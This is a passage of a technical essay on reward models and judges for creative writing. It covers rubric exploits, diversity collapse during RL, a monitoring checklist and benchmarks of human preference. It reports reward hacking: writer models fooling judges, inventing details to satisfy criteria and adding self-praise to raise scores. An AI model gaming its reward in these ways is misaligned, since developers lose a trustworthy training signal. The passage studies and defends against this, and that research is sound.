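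These edits cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the condition on agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488. The judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences didn't improve, going from 65.0% to 64.9%.

More than a third of the attempts still worked after the standard repair. The figures are approximate because, in a check, people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the third model reported. Roy and colleagues tested general criteria for chatbots and didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics.

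*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also reports that precise criteria can give an attacker a clear target. Seven of eleven sets of generated rubrics were at least as easy to exploit as one generic rubric, probably because a criterion such as "state the threshold" forces the model to invent a threshold when it has no evidence for one. In a eulogy, the criterion "Quotes something she used to say" would be just as risky if the family hadn't supplied a quotation, so it should apply only when the brief contains one.

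Another defence is to make it less predictable which criteria will count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, omitting the same ones for every response in a group. On science questions, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was 57.4 with half the criteria missing and 50.4 with the full rubric. By the last step, the scores had fallen from their peaks by 16.4 and 21.5 points respectively, so the method slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also changes its criteria during training, but on a fixed schedule. If criteria are dropped from a eulogy rubric, truthfulness should always be kept.

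A judge that reasons before it scores isn't a complete defence either, since writer models trained on such judges can still mislead other judges.

### How training reduces variety

Even without any of these faults, a writer model may produce almost the same eulogy for every family. Suppose one eulogy scores 0.90 and fifty quite different ones score 0.89. The model earns the highest average reward by always writing the first. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses GRPO and related methods mathematically and concludes that training on a single number tends to reduce variety.

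Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured the loss in fiction. They gave four successive versions of one 32-billion-parameter model story openings from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website. Human authors tend to stay on a subject for a while and then jump. For the *New Yorker* stories, the variation in the size of these jumps was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after training to imitate example answers, and 22% below after preference training. Surprise and conflict also gave way to neutral sentences.

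By the final stage, the differences in style between the three sources were over 90% smaller in the model's continuations than in the human stories. Although the model had at least 40% of each story to work from, it continued literary stories in much the same style as amateur ones.

Preference training may not be the main cause of sameness. Nik Khah and Bahreini had an unrelated model measure how predictable each story was. Trained models' stories were 7–9% less surprising in one model family and 24–25% less in the other, and nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Earlier research cited in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* found instead that variety survived that stage and fell during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers should therefore measure variety just before reinforcement learning starts, so they don't blame the reward for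 an earlier loss.

The type of reward also affects variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, compared with 88% for programming rewards. But the instruction-following models' stories were no better than the base model's, so this isn't evidence that such rewards are good for fiction.

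### Rewarding variety

The most direct remedy is to include variety in the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) gives a common form:

reward of text i = quality of text i × diversity of text i,

where diversity measures how much the text differs from the others in its group. The DARLING method, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), uses a trained classifier to sort texts by meaning for this purpose.

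Suppose diversity is the share of the other texts that take a different approach. Five of six eulogies are about the honey jars, and each has a quality of 0.8. The sixth is about the grandmother teaching children to light the smoker, and has a quality of 0.7. Each honey eulogy differs from one of the other five, so its reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The sixth differs from all five and gets 0.7. Training will favour it strongly, which is what the developer wants. But a rambling eulogy about her bus pass, with a quality of 0.3, would also have earned a higher reward than the honey eulogies. A minimum quality score would prevent this.

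*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a group of stories for variety in genre, style, tone and names. That suits a user who wants ideas for a story, but it would harm a eulogy, where the brief fixes the genre and most of the tone. The diversity reward should cover only what the brief leaves open, such as the anecdote or the opening.

Other methods affect variety less directly. Yang and colleagues found that randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria kept responses more varied late in training, while the model trained on the full rubric came to rely on templates. *Creative Priming* trains a separate priming process so that learning to be creative doesn't reinforce any particular text.

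Conditioning the reward on purpose might also restore some variety, but no published experiment seems to test this directly. It should increase variety between briefs, because the reward would no longer favour one generic text for the eulogy, the bedtime story and the magazine, as the pooled score did in the earlier example.

Conditioning probably doesn't increase variety within one brief. One eulogy still scores highest, and training pushes the model towards it. A stricter standard could even reduce variety, because fewer texts would meet it. A developer who wants variety both across briefs and within each one therefore needs a diversity term in addition to the brief in the reward.

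To test this, the developer can have the model write ten texts for each of several briefs that share one request, then convert the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent content or style. The average distance between texts for the same brief measures variety within that brief. If conditioning works, the distance between texts for different briefs should grow relative to that average.

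### A monitoring checklist

The first check below comes before training. The others can run every 20 steps, the interval Yang and colleagues used, on about 200 texts. They rely on the same unseen briefs and outside judge used to decide when to stop training. The warning sign is a reward that rises while the outside score falls. The size of the gap between the two means little, because one judge may be stricter.

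The 80% threshold comes from Nik Khah and Bahreini. The rule for recurring patterns comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which used it for judges of mathematics answers. The other thresholds are starting points for a developer to adjust after a trial run.

| Check | Reward most at risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chooses between a story and the same words in random order | Judge | It picks the real story in fewer than 80% of pairs |
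| Reward and outside score on the same texts | All | The reward rises and the outside score falls at two checks in a row |
| Share of texts with the same word, theme, opening or fault, across unrelated briefs | Single score | 5 points above the starting level at two checks in a row |
| Average length for the same briefs | Single score, judge | Up 20% with no gain in the outside score |
| Newly met criteria that a stronger judge rejects | Rubric | Over 30%, or rising at three checks in a row |
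| Criteria about faults to avoid | Rubric | The share met falls by 3 points while other criteria improve |
| Groups in which every text gets full marks | Rubric, judge | Over 20% of groups |
| Score after deleting any praise of the text from the text itself | Judge | Down 5% or more |
| A reader matches two texts for one request to their briefs | Conditioned reward model | Wrong for more than one pair in five |
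| Average distance between texts for the same brief | All | 10% below the starting level |

After an alarm, the developer should read about twenty of the texts before changing anything. If the fault is real, it is usually best to return to the last copy of the model saved before the fault spread, add a penalty or repair the criterion, and continue training. If only the last check fails, the individual texts may still be good, and adding a diversity term makes more sense than writing a new rubric.

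## Testing the reward against human readers

Monitoring can reveal that training has gone wrong, but it can't show whether the reward ranks texts as their intended readers would. The developer has to ask those readers, ideally before training as well as after it, because a reward that ranks eulogies badly will train a model to write bad eulogies even if monitoring detects no problem.

### Collecting judgments under a brief

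The readers should resemble the audience. For the eulogy, they could be people who have been to a funeral in the past year, whether or not they know anything about writing. For the bedtime story, they could be parents who read both texts to a child, and for the magazine, editors or regular readers of literary magazines. General crowd workers would be a poor substitute for the editors, since Marco and colleagues found that lay readers and critics mostly value different things.

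Each reader gets the full brief and two texts in random order, and chooses the text that would serve the audience better. Readers judging eulogies should hear the texts, because the mourners will hear them too. As in the reversal test, readers should judge every pair under at least two briefs.

The next step is to measure how often readers with the same brief agree, because this limits how well any reward can score. Let q be the probability that a reader picks the text that most such readers would prefer. Two readers then agree with probability

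agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

If two readers agree on 65% of pairs, a perfect reward would match a single reader about 77% of the time and the majority of five readers about 92% of the time. An accuracy of 72% is close to the limit if the labels come from single readers, but far below it if they come from panels of five.

The results should include the accuracy for each purpose and the accuracy on reversed pairs. Suppose 20% of pairs reverse, and two rewards score as follows:

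| Reward | Stable pairs | Reversed pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Conditioned | 78% | 75% | 77.4% |

The conditioned reward is much better on the pairs where the brief matters and slightly worse on the rest, but the overall figures differ by only 3.4 points. If the prompt doesn't mention the purpose, a single score always has 50% accuracy on reversed pairs.

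Developers who train with GRPO should also check how often the candidate with the highest reward in a whole group is the one readers like best. When Spangher and colleagues did this for stories on Reddit, the model that read the stories picked the readers' favourite 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria model. Across their tasks, the same drop in general accuracy reduced the number of correct picks more when the candidates were close in quality, as they will be when a capable writer model answers one prompt several times.

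### Votes as a substitute for readers

Panels like these are expensive, so some tests of rewards for fiction use judgments people already made for other reasons. The 2,480 test pairs in *LitBench* come from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

Raw votes are a poor guide, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 votes. The winner needed a clear lead and had to be the later story, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Finally, the researchers removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one. They filtered 43,827 training pairs in the same way. Small reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of less carefully chosen pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy, lower than the same small model reached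 with the filtered pairs.

The best trained reward model, a standard Bradley-Terry model, agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. A generative model did about as well when it answered without reasoning first, but reached only 72% when it reasoned. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. In several of the prompts they tried, the researchers asked the judges which story Reddit users would upvote. This named the audience, so the judges may already have had some of the benefit of a brief.

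An upvote shows that a user of one forum liked a story enough to click, but not whether the story would work for a purpose other than entertaining that forum's users. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. But a surprising joke at the end could easily ruin a eulogy. The researchers also note that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

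A reward model that agrees well with votes on human stories may also be only weakly predictive of readers' preferences among a writer model's stories. *LitBench* had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used its reward model to pick the best and worst. When 46 crowd workers compared these, they chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. That is a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

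A judge trained on such votes has the same limits. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* relies on such a judge, with 32 billion parameters, and acknowledges that agreement with the judge wouldn't establish quality as people see it.

### Texts without obvious faults

WritingPreferenceBench, the test in *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by 20 language models. The pairs cover 51 categories, including eulogies, which the paper groups into eight genres. After software removed texts with serious errors, 11 trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, using standards for each genre. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

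Untrained judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs, about the same as single-score reward models (52.7%). The much higher 81.8% for generative reward models is one model's English score. That model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, closer to what Xu and colleagues found.

The low average for single scores is also somewhat unfair because one of the four models, AceMath-7B, was built for mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% in English, level with the second-best generative model. The English results for AceMath-7B and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in every genre but one, which is probably a copying error.

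The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore also report the accuracy of always picking the longer text.

Accuracy varies widely between genres, even for the better models. These are English results:

| Genre | RM-Mistral-7B (single score) | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) |
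|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 65.2% | 79.3% | 70.3% |
| Promotional writing | 60.0% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| Non-fiction | 54.8% | 91.4% | 68.0% |
| Fiction | 62.9% | 89.6% | 65.7% |
| Humour | 64.9% | 72.9% | 58.5% |
| Poetry | 72.0% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Scripts | 78.3% | 85.9% | 34.8% |
| Role-playing | 44.8% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

Some of these swings are noise. Judging by the percentages, the English set has only about 25 pairs of poems, 23 of scripts and 29 of role-playing texts, and the Chinese set has about 11 pairs of poems. AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the paper gives as an example of catastrophic failure, would then be two correct answers out of 11.

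The result for scripts is harder to dismiss because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the English scripts. The annotators' standards for scripts covered believable dialogue, stage directions, sound effects and props. The judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance, so the judges may have marked the scripts as if they were stories.

If that is the cause, giving judges the criteria should help. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested this with newer models on 263 pairs from the same benchmark. Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, also covers research reports, surveys and medical reviews. The judges saw each pair in both orders, first without criteria and then with them:

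| Judge | Without criteria | With criteria | Verdict changed with the order (no criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
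| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The judges' average accuracy was 57.7% without criteria and 57.8% with them. Only GPT-5.2 gained noticeably, and with 263 pairs even a gain of 4.5 points could be due to chance. On research reports, adding criteria raised average accuracy from about 55% to 71%, so judges can use criteria that describe things they can check. The judges in this test are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better on creative writing.

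Changed verdicts hide some of what a judge knows. If a judge never declares a tie, every pair on which its verdict changes counts as half right, so

accuracy on consistent pairs = (overall accuracy − share changed / 2) / (1 − share changed).

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash this gives (0.584 − 0.31) / 0.38, or about 72%. For Kimi-K2.6 it gives only 57%, although Kimi was the most consistent judge. A developer could therefore get a fairly good signal from DeepSeek by discarding every comparison where the order matters, but that would remove most of the comparisons.

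### Professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on 1,000 paragraphs written by a language model and then edited by professional writers. The edited version counted as better, and each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. The finished model takes only the text as input, without the prompt, and outputs a single score.

One test of the reward model used 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, with 20 generated edits of each. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a random edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original, and it came first in all three domains.

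Across all pairs, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. A single writer agreed only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and about 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Because agreement rose with the score difference, a developer could use the score to reject clearly worse texts and leave close calls to a judge that reads the brief.

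This is some of the best evidence for a single score, since one model helped with three kinds of writing. But the writers compared versions of the same draft, and the edits mostly removed clichés, needless exposition and clumsy sentences, which are faults under almost any brief. The study didn't have them choose between two good texts that suit different readers.

The same paper combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments, on which the reward model averaged 74.3%. One of the datasets pairs human writing with AI writing, and the human text always counts as the better one. The reward model scored 99.8% on it and GPT-4o 7.5%. A commercial detector of AI text, which does not measure quality, scored 100%. Without that dataset, the reward model's average falls to 67.9%. It scored 67.3% on pairs in which people wrote both texts and 51.0% on preferences from a public chatbot site.

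Chakrabarty and colleagues' model did even worse on whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models by having them pick the best of four stories, which a random guess gets right 25% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues' model scored 24.0%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing model, and 75.0% for a reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Most of the labels started as votes by four language models, which people then checked, so the low score may partly reflect a difference between professional writers' taste and language models' taste. Either way, a reward model that works for edited paragraphs needs a new test before anyone uses it for stories.

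Professionals also disagree with one another, especially about overall verdicts. For Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, three copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers to questions, and decided whether each text was "slop", or generic, low-quality writing that seems to come from an AI. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

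kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The editors called about 36% of articles slop. Two editors who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on 54% of articles, so 54% agreement gives a kappa of zero. The kappa values were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, although kappa somewhat understates the agreement because the share of slop was low. Agreement was fair to moderate on news alone.

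The editors agreed much more about where the problems were. In news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages they marked overlapped, depending on the pair of editors. Readers who disagree about whether a eulogy is good may still agree on which sentence spoils it, so it is worth asking them to mark the passage that decided their choice.

The faults that predicted whether a text was judged slop also depended on the kind of text. In news articles they were mainly irrelevance, padding, bias, incoherence and an unsuitable tone, and in the short answers they were factual errors and poor structure. This fits the view that standards depend on purpose, but the articles averaged 871 words and the answers 55, so length may explain part of the difference.

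### The missing comparison

A fair test of a conditioned reward would compare it with a single score on the same creative texts, with labels from people who judged each pair under stated purposes. No published study seems to have done this. The closest ones each lack at least one part:

| Study | Labels | What the reward could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Professional writers' rankings | The text | A conditioned reward |
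| *Beyond Correctness* | Annotators with genre standards | The request, or general criteria | A second purpose for each pair |
| Chen and colleagues | The same annotators | Criteria, or none | A second purpose for each pair |
| Xu and colleagues | The same annotators | A generated rubric, or none | A second purpose, and matched training |
| *LiteraryTaste* | 60 individual readers | The reader's past choices or stated tastes | Any stated purpose |

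The synthetic reversal data from Pitis and colleagues has two contexts for each pair, but language models supplied the labels. WEval mostly measures whether a text meets its requirements.

The last study in the table is the closest in design, though its models are fitted to individual readers rather than to purposes. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) had 60 people each choose the short literary extract they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The readers agreed only minimally. A small model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and training on 15 choices gave about 70%. A model trained on majority votes predicted the majority with 67.7% accuracy, no better than a language model that had none of the readers' data.

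The two models had to predict different things, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure what conditioning adds. One person's taste may be more consistent than a small group's majority, and so easier to predict. To isolate the effect of conditioning, both models would have to predict the same person's choices.

Chung and colleagues also surveyed the readers about their tastes, but the answers helped little in predicting what they chose. People seem better at choosing than at explaining their choices, so any method that relies on stated criteria may have the same problem. A brief doesn't require this self-knowledge, however. The granddaughter knows that she will be reading at a funeral on Thursday, even if she can't say what kind of prose moves her.

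### A design for the experiment

The missing experiment needs no new methods, only labels that nobody has collected. One version would run as follows:

1. Write 400 requests that leave the purpose open, like the one about the grandmother who kept bees. Give each request two full briefs, chosen from four purposes: a eulogy, a bedtime story, a magazine story and a wedding toast.
2. For each request, make two pairs of texts. In one pair, the writer model writes both texts for the same brief, because those are the texts a reward has to rank in GRPO. In the other, it writes one text for each brief, which should produce more reversals.
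3. Have five suitable readers judge every pair under each of its two briefs, using different readers for each brief.
4. On separate requests, collect 10,000 training judgments, from one reader each on 5,000 pairs under both briefs.
5. Train two reward models from the same starting point on those judgments. One reads the request and the text, and the other also reads the brief.
6. Test both on the 800 pairs, along with a judge that has general criteria and the same judge with the brief and a rubric based on it.

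The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If 20% of pairs reverse, ignoring the brief costs a single score up to 10 points of accuracy, so a conditioned reward that recovers half of this would lead by 5. Suppose exactly one of the two rewards is right on 25% of the panels' verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

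n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 independent verdicts.

Verdicts on the same request aren't independent, so doubling the number of verdicts is safer. Judging each of the 800 pairs under two briefs gives 1,600 verdicts, or 400 for each purpose, enough to estimate accuracy for each purpose to within about 5 points.

If panels of five are right 92% of the time, about 231 of the 800 pairs will appear to reverse, but only about 136 of those reversals will be real. The rest will be mistakes by one of the panels. A second set of panels should therefore judge the 231 pairs again. Keeping only those that reverse in the same direction both times would leave about 120 pairs, about 94% of them genuine. These estimates assume that all pairs are equally hard to judge, so a pilot should check them first.

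Two further tests can reuse the existing human labels. The first gives the conditioned reward the wrong one of the two briefs. If its accuracy on the reversed pairs doesn't fall sharply, it isn't using the brief. The second adds a few words such as "for her funeral" to each request, as many users would anyway, and scores the texts again with the single-score model. If that model then matches the conditioned reward's accuracy, a full brief adds little to a well-phrased prompt.

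A reward can be accurate on pairs and still train a model poorly, so the last step is to train a small writer model on each reward and have new panels compare the models' texts. With 200 new briefs, this test has about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split.

The experiment needs about 21,300 human judgments: 8,000 for the test pairs, 2,310 for the second panels, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for the final comparison. At a dollar each, they would cost about $21,000. Professional readers would cost more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for ten rankings of three texts, or about $3.30 per comparison, and at that rate the total would be roughly $70,000. A developer with less money could start with the judge, which needs no training data, and pay for only the first 8,000 judgments.
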